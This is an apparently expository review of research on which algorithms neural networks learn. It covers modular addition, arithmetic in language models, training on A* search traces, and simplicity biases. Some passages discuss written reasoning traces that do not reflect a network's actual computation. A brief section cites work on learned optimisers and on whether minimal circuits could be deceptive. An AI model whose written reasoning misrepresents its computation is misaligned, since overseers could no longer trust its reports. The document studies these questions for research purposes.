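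Pizza, unlike clock, fails when the points for two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the procedure can't give different answers for the two sums, 8 and 10. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared one-layer transformers trained on addition that wraps at 59. In a standard transformer, the attention weights depend on the input, which allows the network to multiply quantities from the two numbers. In another version, they kept all the attention weights constant. Both networks learned the task perfectly, but the two procedures predict different scores for a possible answer c:

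clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula explained 75%. With its three main circles, the constant-attention network got 91.4% of sums right, while the standard network still got 100%. Both formulas favour the same answer unless the extra factor is close to zero. Someone could not tell the two networks apart from their chosen answers alone, but seeing all the scores would provide evidence that they differed.

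Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that mixed standard and constant attention. As the share of standard attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at a larger share. They suggest that attention makes multiplication easy and the other layers can readily compute absolute values, so each network learns the procedure that suits whichever of these parts is stronger.

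Some networks used neither the clock nor the pizza procedure. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other procedures unexplained.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem about remainders into smaller ones. For example, to find the remainder when 10 + 3 is divided by 12, we can divide by 3 and by 4 instead. Both divisions leave a remainder of 1, and 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 for which that is true, so it is the answer.

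This exact method doesn't work for 59 because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to use. The proposed algorithm uses approximate groups instead of sets of numbers with the same remainder. Each neuron, a single unit within a layer, responds to a group of answers that lie close together when the numbers are placed around a circle in steps of a certain size. Other neurons use different step sizes and so group the answers differently. The correct answer gets support from every grouping, while each wrong answer gets support from only some. The number of groupings required grows only with the logarithm of the number at which the sums wrap.

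McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They fitted the input to each neuron with sine waves, as the theory requires, then replaced the real values with the fitted ones. This did not reduce accuracy across a wide range of training settings. They think clock and pizza are one algorithm with minor differences, like two breadth-first search programs that follow the same strategy but store their data in different structures.

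*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with some of the same authors, questions whether clock occurs at all. The researchers compared hundreds of trained networks and also examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They looked at groups of neurons together, just after attention, where clock and pizza should differ. Networks with standard attention and networks with constant attention both formed the filled disc of midpoints expected from pizza. They conclude that clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

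Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the networks' output scores and how these responded to small changes in the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relied mainly on the shape of an intermediate representation. The two groups therefore disagree partly about which measurement identifies an algorithm. The later paper also reports a network whose neurons formed a torus, the surface of a ring, instead of the disc. Its design passed the two numbers on side by side rather than adding their representations. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family of solutions, because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc.

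### Addition by many heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from general text instead of from a table of sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the circuit, meaning the parts of the model that mattered for these problems. When they set everything outside the circuit to its average value, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

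In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. Most of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and add a little to the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Suppose a second raises the scores of results that end in 8, and a third does the same for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The results 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, but only 158, the correct answer, also fits the third.

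Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to types like these. A neuron qualified for a type if the problems that most activated it overlapped enough with those the type's rule predicted. Removing all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. If several other heuristics support each answer, that would explain the remaining accuracy.

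Nikankin and colleagues also found that, on average, the problems the model got wrong had more applicable heuristics than the ones it got right, but those heuristics together gave the correct answer slightly less support. They acknowledge that people chose the categories, and that these models read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to column addition.

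*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a very different account of addition, finding that language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a position around a circle with a position along a line. Removing the helix from a layer's activations harmed addition about as much as disabling the whole layer. Both papers include Pythia-6.9B, whose method one calls trigonometry and the other a bag of heuristics. The two accounts may be compatible, because a model could store numbers on a helix and then use many separate neurons to read off the answer.

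The bag of heuristics also closely resembles the abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose. In both, each neuron raises the scores of a group of possible answers, and the correct answer scores highest because it belongs to more of the groups or its score is raised more. The main difference is that the small networks use a few evenly spaced groupings that cover every sum, while the language models use a mixture of rules that sometimes fail to activate when they should. Whether this makes one an algorithm and the other a collection of heuristics depends on how regular a method must be to count as an algorithm.

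Changing a network's attention or its training graphs was enough to change the procedure it learned from correct answers to the same problem. For addition, this is true at least at the level of detail that Zhong and colleagues used, though their two procedures may be the same when described more coarsely. The path-finding procedures are harder to treat as the same, because merging reachable sets involves comparing alternatives and climbing a tree from the goal does not.

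## Training on the steps of a search as well as its answers

If the training text includes a solver's steps as well as its answers, the loss can penalise a network for departing from those steps, which might seem to close the algorithm gap. Researchers have tested this mostly with A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths.

### An A* search written out as text

For every cell n that it reaches in a maze, A* computes

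f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start, and h(n) is an estimate of the number left. In a grid, the usual estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest f and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it follows its records back to the start to get the route. With this estimate, the route is always a shortest one.

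Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, made A* print a line whenever it opens or closes a cell. In their smallest example, a maze of three cells by three, the start is at (0, 2), the goal is at (1, 0) and a wall blocks (1, 2):

| Trace | Meaning |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Open the start: no steps taken, an estimated 3 to go |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Explore the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Open its only free neighbour |
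| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Explore that cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Open one neighbour |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Open the other |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Explore the first |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Open the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Reach the goal |

The cells (0, 0) and (1, 1) tie at f = 3. A* happens to close (0, 0) first and reaches the goal from there, so it never explores (1, 1). The route comes after the trace: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0).

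A transformer reads the start, the goal and the walls, then learns to predict the trace and the route one token at a time. If x is the maze and y₁ to y_m are the tokens of the trace followed by the route, the basic loss is

loss = −Σ_i log P(y_i | x, y₁, …, y_{i−1})

During training, the network always continues from the correct earlier tokens, but in a test it continues from the tokens it has produced itself, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

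### Searchformer

On more than 90% of the test mazes, Lehnert and colleagues' networks reproduced A*'s text, thousands of tokens long, without an error. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, networks trained on traces of A*'s steps also did much better at finding routes than networks trained on routes alone, including much larger ones.

The researchers also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A network with 45 million weights had 64 attempts at each of 200 new puzzles. It found an optimal solution to 86.8% of them when trained on solutions alone and 90.8% when also trained on traces.

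Lehnert and colleagues then tried to shorten the traces. For each training puzzle, the network wrote 32 traces, and they kept the shortest that ended in an optimal solution, if it was shorter than the original. After three rounds of further training on these examples, the network, now called Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the test puzzles optimally, and its traces were 26.8% shorter than A*'s. They conclude that the network had discovered a more efficient way to search.

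Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues question this conclusion in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026). The selection rewarded short traces and optimal solutions, but nobody checked whether the shortened traces described possible searches. A trace can become shorter because the search examines fewer states or because the network does some necessary steps internally without writing them out, and the trace's length doesn't show which happened.

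### Checking whether the traces are valid

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, built a program that checks each trace line by line, keeping its own open and closed lists. A trace fails if a line is malformed, opens a wall or a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, closes a cell that isn't open, or closes a cell twice. It also fails if it never closes the goal or if the final route differs from the one the trace implies. One error is enough to fail a trace with thousands of correct lines. But the list of errors doesn't include closing a cell whose f is not the lowest, so a trace could pass as a consistent search without being exactly an A* search.

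The researchers trained networks with about 380 million weights on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, and tested them on mazes from five generators. Three generators make mazes without loops. Wilson's algorithm makes every such maze equally likely, Kruskal's tends to leave short dead ends, and a randomised depth-first search creates long corridors. The other two allow loops. The "drunkard's walk" follows a random path to create open caves, and the Searchformer generator turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls.

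One network was trained on Wilson mazes and another on Searchformer mazes, both with correct traces. When the Wilson network found a correct route, its trace was valid 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the test mazes, compared with 81% to 93% for the Searchformer network. Traces were valid less often on harder problems. A network trained on Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of those solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of those solutions had valid traces.

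Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct route, but their own totals suggest a closer connection. Across all five kinds of test maze, only about 3% of the Wilson network's invalid traces and 10% of the other network's came with a correct route. The checker exaggerates the connection somewhat because it marks any trace that the final route contradicts as invalid, but correct routes without valid traces were clearly exceptions.

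There is better evidence that the Wilson network had not learned A* as a general procedure. The researchers gave it 100 grids with open space between the start and the goal, which A* solves with very little work. The network solved five, and often kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The researchers then shuffled the traces among the training examples. Each example still had the correct route for its maze, but the trace before it came from a different maze. The table shows how many routes each network got right:

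| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer | Correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer | Swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

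The networks trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace. Their traces typically began by exploring a cell other than the start, or moved into walls. But these networks usually did at least as well as the networks trained on correct traces, and did far better on two kinds of maze with loops. A second pair of Searchformer-maze networks, trained from different starting weights, ranked the same way on every kind of maze.

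Because the researchers assigned the swapped traces at random, a network can at best write a plausible trace for some other maze. That trace contains no information about the maze the network has to solve, so the network must compute the route in its activations. The only text that helps is the part of the route it has already written.

It is less clear why irrelevant traces help at all. They may teach the network which cells are next to each other, since that is the same in every maze. The extra tokens may also let it do more computation. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that fixed filler text, such as a list of animals, raised some large language models' accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. But in one multiplication test, filler still helped when the researchers prevented the model from using the question while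 it processed the filler, so extra computation on the question can't explain that gain.

Training on a mix of correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. A network trained on a mixture may be unable to rely on its traces or to learn to ignore them.

### Reinforcement learning on the answers

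Valmeekam and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, which made the networks more likely to repeat attempts that succeeded. They tested each network on the kind of maze it had trained on, among others:

| Network | Correct routes, before and after | Valid traces among them, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
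| Searchformer, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

In the third network, the share of all mazes with both a correct route and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39% after reinforcement learning. So the training added correct routes with invalid traces, and it also made the network stop writing valid traces for some mazes where it previously had.

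Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces can improve a network's answers without being the computation that produces them. They accept that a trace can have a readable meaning, but think this may only reflect the network's training text. Kambhampati and colleagues tentatively propose that a trace works as an addition to the prompt, and that some additions make a correct answer more likely whether or not they make sense to a person.

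The swapped traces show that a network can reach high accuracy without a meaningful trace. They do not show that a network trained on correct traces doesn't use them, since two networks may have similar accuracy even if only one uses its trace to find a route.

A more direct test measures how much the answer depends on what the network computes at each written step. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) ran this test on several small tasks. The steps strongly affected the answer on a task that requires combining two facts in order, but had no clear connection to it on comparison and sorting, which the network could also learn without written steps. Whether a network uses its written steps therefore seems to depend on whether it can learn the task without them.

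### Larger models and longer problems

Results from small networks trained on mazes may not apply to large reasoning models. To partly address this, Valmeekam and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English. On the depth-first mazes, it found 99.3% of routes after training on correct traces, 78.2% after training on routes alone and 76.6% after training on swapped traces. Whenever the model trained on correct traces solved one of these mazes, its trace was also valid. The researchers describe the results as largely consistent with their earlier ones, since even swapped traces raised accuracy far above the untrained model's 1.3%. But swapped traces were no better than no traces, and correct ones were much better, which is the opposite of what the small-network results suggested.

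Some of the same researchers found a similar pattern in school mathematics. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small transformers on word problems in which each quantity depends on others, so that a program could check every step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations:

| Training traces | All training lengths | 15 operations | 20 operations |
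|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

A network that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the network trained on swapped traces was almost useless on long problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a grid of the same size, whereas longer word problems require more steps in sequence.

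A serious objection to the view that traces don't contribute to a model's answers is that some computations need more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated an upper bound on the length of a chain of dependent operations in one forward pass. For Google's language model Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,662 basic operations, such as additions and multiplications. Any longer chain has to pass through written tokens. Solving a maze need not come close to this limit, because a network can merge paths. Qwen3-8B found 99.7% of the routes through Wilson mazes without writing a trace.

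Even when a network needs its trace, the trace may fail a validity check. The scrambled traces in the table never passed, but they still contained useful values and ended in intact sentences. The network trained on correct traces also wrote some invalid ones. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers had invalid traces. In nearly half of these 750 cases, a step used the wrong quantity but this didn't change the answer, because the value was the same or a later step multiplied it by zero. A validity check would reject such a trace even though most of its arithmetic may have contributed to the answer.

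### Why a valid trace still leaves the procedure open

The written steps of a search are also outputs, and many algorithms can produce them. Suppose a network learns to write out minimax for Nim. Given heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it labels all 120 positions "won" or "lost", starting with the smallest, and then gives its move. It might work out each label from earlier ones, as minimax does. But it could also apply the exclusive-or rule to each position separately, which would give the same labels and move without using any earlier label.

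Editing the trace would distinguish these two procedures. The only winning move from 3, 4, 5 is to 1, 4, 5, a lost position. If a researcher changes the label of 1, 4, 5 to "won" before the network labels 3, 4, 5, a network that uses the earlier labels in its trace will label 3, 4, 5 "lost", while one that applies the exclusive-or rule will still label it "won".

If the edit changes the label, that leaves a much narrower range of possible procedures than the final move alone did. The network has to check whether any of 12 recorded labels is "lost". Whether it checks them one by one or all at once, the network and its written record together carry out a search.

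Some tasks force a network to use its steps. In *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a transformer looks for rewards in a hidden tree. The surrounding program reveals a position's branches and estimated value only after the network chooses to visit that position, so the network's steps determine what information it receives. Transformers trained on the records of several search strategies learned to approximate those strategies, with some success on deeper trees.

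We still don't know how the network chooses each step. It might compare the estimated values of all the unvisited positions, or follow a rule such as "stay on the current branch until its value drops". A similar uncertainty arises when a network writes out a depth-first search. Ma and Sojoudi designed a two-layer transformer that picks any unvisited neighbour, and deeper ones that first check whether the target is within range. On a graph where the two-layer transformer and a deeper one pick the same neighbours, they write identical traces, although only the deeper one looks ahead before each step.

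## What the biases of training make more likely

When a network's answers fit two algorithms equally well, only the prior odds can tell us which one it is more likely to be running. For a trained network, those odds depend on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. People have argued both that this bias makes search more likely and that it makes search less likely.

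### Search as a short program

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may favour search because training tends towards simple solutions, and a search procedure is a compressed form of all the answers it can produce. For example, a general program for solving mazes can take less space than a list of every turn through one long maze. A method that looked hard enough for short programs might therefore find a general maze solver even if it trained on a single maze. They expect the effect to be strongest in games such as chess and Go, where positions vary enormously but the same heuristic-guided tree search works for all of them. Search would not have this advantage in noughts and crosses, because a few rules solve the game perfectly.

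They also offer a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Optimisation comes in bits, and each bit halves the remaining options. Training can supply P bits in total. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation uses up f(x) of them, and the rest go into ready-made answers, divided equally among the situations. The best x is the one that maximises

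(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, so search supplies only 5 of the roughly 1,000 bits that each situation gets. With 100 situations, it supplies 50 of the 125 bits, and with 200, it supplies all 100.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that no ready-made answer helps in more than one situation. But a single chess heuristic can apply to millions of positions, so training doesn't have to divide its effort among them, and search loses much of its advantage. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes questionable simplifications.

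### What a search costs to run and to build

A short program can take a long time to run. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to work against search, because it rewards working out heuristics during training instead of leaving the network to do that work when it runs. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that networks normally face this kind of pressure, because their computation and memory are fixed and whatever they spend on search is unavailable for better heuristics. It also argues that training does not favour short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this, but concedes that nobody really knows what kinds of program training favours.

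Hubinger and colleagues speculatively conjectured that the smallest circuit for a task never contains an optimiser. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* explores how this could fail. For some tasks, the fastest solution might be to learn or search for a good policy on the spot, and then even the smallest circuit would do so. It is unclear whether such tasks exist, since a circuit could instead have the finished policy built in, if the policy is small enough.

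Hubinger and colleagues consider search more likely in a recurrent network, which passes information from one step to the next, because it has more time to complete a search than a network that must answer in one pass.

Training also has to reach the search through small changes to the weights, most of which reduce the loss. A component that scores future positions is useless until another component generates them, so a partly built search may not reduce the loss at all. But some searches can develop gradually. In the path-finding networks that merged sets of reachable points, each additional working layer extended the range and so solved more problems. In chess, looking one reply ahead already prevents some blunders. The difficulty of building a search piece by piece therefore depends on the task, and it isn't a general reason to rule search out.

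### Scoring the Nim programs

The argument from compression also depends on how one measures simplicity. Suppose a Nim program only has to determine whether a position is won or lost, and its code is in a Python-like language where each character takes 8 bits. The language has no bitwise operators, but it supplies the rules of the game as a function `m`, which lists the positions one move away.

| Program | Code | Length in bits |
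|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | `w=lambda p:sorted(p)[1]<max(p)` | 240 |
| Minimax | `w=lambda p:any([not w(q)for q in m(p)])` | 312 |
| Minimax with stored labels | `w=cache(lambda p:any([not w(q)for q in m(p)]))` | 368 |
| Exclusive-or rule | `w=lambda p:any(p)and(sum(p)%2 or w([h//2 for h in p]))` | 432 |
| Table | 512 one-bit answers and 33 characters to look them up | 776 |

The heuristic classifies a position as won if the two largest heaps differ. It is right whenever one heap is empty, so a preference for short programs would select it if the training data contained only those positions. But the shortest program that is right in all 512 positions is a search.

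Counting running time as well as length changes how programs rank. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) describes Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. A related proposal in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) gives a program of length L and running time t a weight of 2^(−L)/t, which amounts to the same score.

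For three heaps of 1,000 counters each, a step is one position that minimax labels or one binary column that the exclusive-or rule checks. Plain minimax labels a position again each time it reaches that position by a new route, so it takes more than 2^3000 steps, which add over 3,000 bits to its score. Minimax with stored labels takes about a billion steps, which add only 30 bits, for a total of 398. The exclusive-or rule finds an odd column after four steps, which add 2 bits, for a total of 434. Plain minimax therefore drops from first place to last among the programs that can answer, but minimax with stored labels still ranks above the rule, despite being hundreds of millions of times slower.

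Other choices of measure or language rank the rule first. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* treats Levin complexity as one of a continuum of ways to combine program length and running time. If the logarithm of the running time is given triple weight, minimax with stored labels scores 458 and the rule scores 438. If the language has an exclusive-or operator, the rule shrinks to 25 characters, or 200 bits, and wins whether or not time counts toward the score. A forward pass is more like the million-step limit described earlier than like a logarithmic penalty, because a network saves nothing by leaving layers unused and cannot add any when it runs out. Under that limit, only the rule gives an answer.

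### Small weights and simple functions

Many training methods shrink the weights slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. Two theoretical results connect small weights to different kinds of simplicity. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied looped networks, which apply the same layer as many times as the computation requires. If K is the length of the shortest program for a function, the smallest total weight with which a looped network can compute it approaches K/log₂ K, in suitable units, as K grows. This formula doesn't include running time. A looped network can use the same weights for every step of a search, so a long search needs no more weight than a short one.

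*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) analyses networks without loops, in which each layer adds its result to a running total. In these networks, minimising a measure of the weights comes close to minimising the number of nodes in a circuit that fits the data. A circuit needs separate nodes for each operation, so a search that examines a thousand positions one by one needs separate nodes for each position. The chess network also has no loops, so Jacot's result is more relevant to it than Musat's and weakens the case for a large search. Neither result guarantees that training reaches the minimum, and Musat says the link with program length holds only at the minimum.

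Experiments and calculations also point to a simplicity bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews work on functions with true-or-false inputs and outputs. Networks with random weights are far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, so training starts with a bias towards simple functions. The bias disappears if the starting weights put the network in a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. More data can also outweigh the bias, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. A network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once the better predictions save more description length than the feature adds. On a partly synthetic test, their networks followed the predicted sequence.

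A preference for simple functions can help with the function gap, but it gives no reason to expect minimax over the exclusive-or rule, or the reverse, because both compute the same function. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects more broadly that every predictor favours simplicity under some measure of description length, so identifying a network's simplicity bias can only be the start of an explanation.

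### Procedures that are short for a transformer

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure of simplicity for transformers. They wrote programs in RASP-L, a small language whose basic operations a transformer layer can easily perform, such as changing every token in the same way or gathering information from all tokens that meet a condition. RASP-L has no loops or branches, and each line needs at most one layer.

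They conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably handle longer ones under three conditions:

- a single transformer can do the task at every length;
- the task has a short RASP-L program;
- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The Nim heuristic breaks the third condition when every training position has an empty heap.

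Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks:

| Task | Simple RASP-L program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained up to length 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Trained up to length 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
| Copy symbols that are all different | Yes | Trained up to length 40, perfect at 50 |
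| Sort numbers | Yes | Trained up to length 35 or more, strong at 50 |
| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | No | Failed |
| Add two numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Decide whether the number of 1s is odd | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

They also used the conjecture to make addition easier. Normally the first digit of a sum can depend on carries from all the later ones. The program becomes much shorter if the network writes the answer backwards and markers show which digits belong together. Most networks that trained this way on sums of more than 40 digits got 50-digit sums right, even with the longest possible chains of carries. Networks that wrote the answer forwards failed on those long chains, but began to succeed once the training data contained carry chains of all lengths in equal proportion. Changing either the program's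 length or the variety of the data had the predicted effect, which is better evidence than the table alone.

The conjecture suggests that the type of search matters. RASP-L can't express a search that loops until it finds an answer, but it might express a fixed number of parallel rounds in a few lines if each round is simple. Merging paths is that kind of procedure, but a chess search would need a much longer program.

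Zhou and colleagues present RASP-L as a way to predict which tasks transformers learn, and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether having a short program in RASP, the larger language that RASP-L is based on, makes a task easy to learn, because a large network starts with random weights that mix many computations. The bias also changes with the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that repeat their layers as many times as a problem requires. These handled longer inputs better than ordinary transformers did on tasks that require running a RASP-L program repeatedly, including addition and copying with repeats.

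### More training tasks, more general solutions

Variety in the training data can also determine whether a network stores answers or learns a general method. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to infer a hidden rule from examples. Each rule was a list of eight numbers, **w**. The network saw up to 16 inputs **x** with their outputs, y = **w**·**x** plus random noise, and had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers fixed the number of rules used in training and generated fresh examples for each rule.

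One way to do this is to store every training rule and weigh each by how well it fits the examples. At the noise level used, a rule's weight is proportional to e^(−2E), where E is the sum of its squared errors. If E is 0.5 for one rule and 1.5 for another, the first gets 88% of their combined weight. This method gives the best possible predictions for the training rules but poor ones for new rules. The general alternative is ridge regression, a standard formula that calculates **w** directly from the examples, without stored rules.

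With few training rules, the network's predictions matched the memorising method. As the number of rules grew, they moved towards ridge regression. An eight-layer transformer had a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 rules, or about 16,000 and 33,000. Training on more examples of the same rules moved its predictions towards the memorising method below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even though the memorising method would have given a lower training loss. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2^11 and 2^12 rules. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold further, which fits the idea that small weights favour general solutions.

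These results support only part of the argument for search. Variety favoured a general method over stored answers, but that method was a formula. The memorising method was closer to search, since it compared thousands of candidate rules. In the path-finding experiments, though, a balanced mixture of problems produced a general method that searched. More variety in chess training should make a network rely less on stored positions, but its general method could still be a set of heuristics.

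Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the competition into a quantitative prediction. They used three tasks: the same kind of regression, a classification task, and guessing the mixture of balls in an urn. After N training steps with D different training rules or urns, their formula gives the log odds of the memorising method over the general one as

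log odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. ΔL is how much the memorising method reduces the loss, so the first term is the growing evidence from the data. The second term is the difference in complexity between the two methods, which sets the prior odds. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each method's code together with any data it stored, so the memorising method became more complex as D grew. The network's prediction should be an average of the two methods' predictions, weighted by the posterior odds.

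Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, across 11 training runs for a given setting. In regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average, and it did about as well on the other tasks. It also explains why some networks use the general method at first and memorise later. The complexity term dominates early in training, but the evidence for the memorising method keeps growing. Wider networks memorised more readily, as though the penalty for complexity were smaller for them. The formula covers just two methods, which give different answers, and it doesn't use the networks' weights, so it predicts which function a network approximates but not how the network computes it.

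Researchers disagree about whether the general method lasts. Raventós and colleagues found that above their threshold the smaller network kept moving towards ridge regression, even over two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many urns, and predict that the switch takes disproportionately longer as variety increases. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar pattern in a simplified model of documents and topics, where the general solution appears first and lasts longer with more topics. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds separate memorising and generalising phases.

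*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) may explain the disagreement. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. The general method looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The memorising method works out which of the K chains produced the sequence and retrieves its stored probabilities. The researchers measured the effect of disabling individual connections and found a different circuit for each method.

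There were two thresholds. The first arose because the general circuit took about the same time to form however many chains there were, while the memorising circuit took longer as K grew. Just above this threshold, the general circuit formed first, but the memorising one eventually replaced it. Gibson and colleagues propose that above the second threshold the network can no longer store the chains reliably, so the general method stays. Which method a network uses can therefore depend on how fast each circuit forms and when training stops, as well as on how simple each method is.

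### Sorting networks by what they relearn fastest

The research on task variety compares methods that give different answers, but Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) tried to distinguish two methods that always give the same answer in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*. A network that computes 2x + 2 could double the input and then add 2, or add 1 and then double, which is 2(x + 1). Changing the task to 4x + 2 requires one change to the first method, from doubling to quadrupling, but two changes to the second, which becomes 4(x + ½). Changing it to 4x + 4 requires two changes to the first method and only one to the second. Which new task the network learns faster might therefore indicate which method it used.

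The experiment used 100 small networks with three hidden layers of 8, 4 and 8 units, trained from different starting weights on inputs from −50 to 50. Every network was then retrained on six pairs of tasks: 4x + 2 and 4x + 4, 8x + 2 and 8x + 8, and similar pairs with multipliers of 10, 12, 16 and 20. A network counted as faster on one task of a pair if its loss was lower on more than 60% of batches in the first pass through the data, leaving out batches after both losses had settled. It was labelled with a method if at least five of the six pairs pointed to that method. By this rule, 54 networks were labelled 2(x + 1), 13 were labelled 2x + 2, and 33 got no label.

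If every pair were a fair coin toss, a network would have a 21.9% chance of getting a label, and the chance of at least 67 labels would be less than 1 in 10^13. But the six pairs are very similar, so a network that favours one kind of task in the first pair will probably favour it in the others, whatever the reason. The calculation therefore shows that the preferences are not due to chance, but it doesn't show that they come from two algorithms. The researchers also added two pairs, with multipliers of 32 and 64, and repeated the labelling with every possible choice of six pairs out of the eight. The labels agreed about 85% of the time on average.

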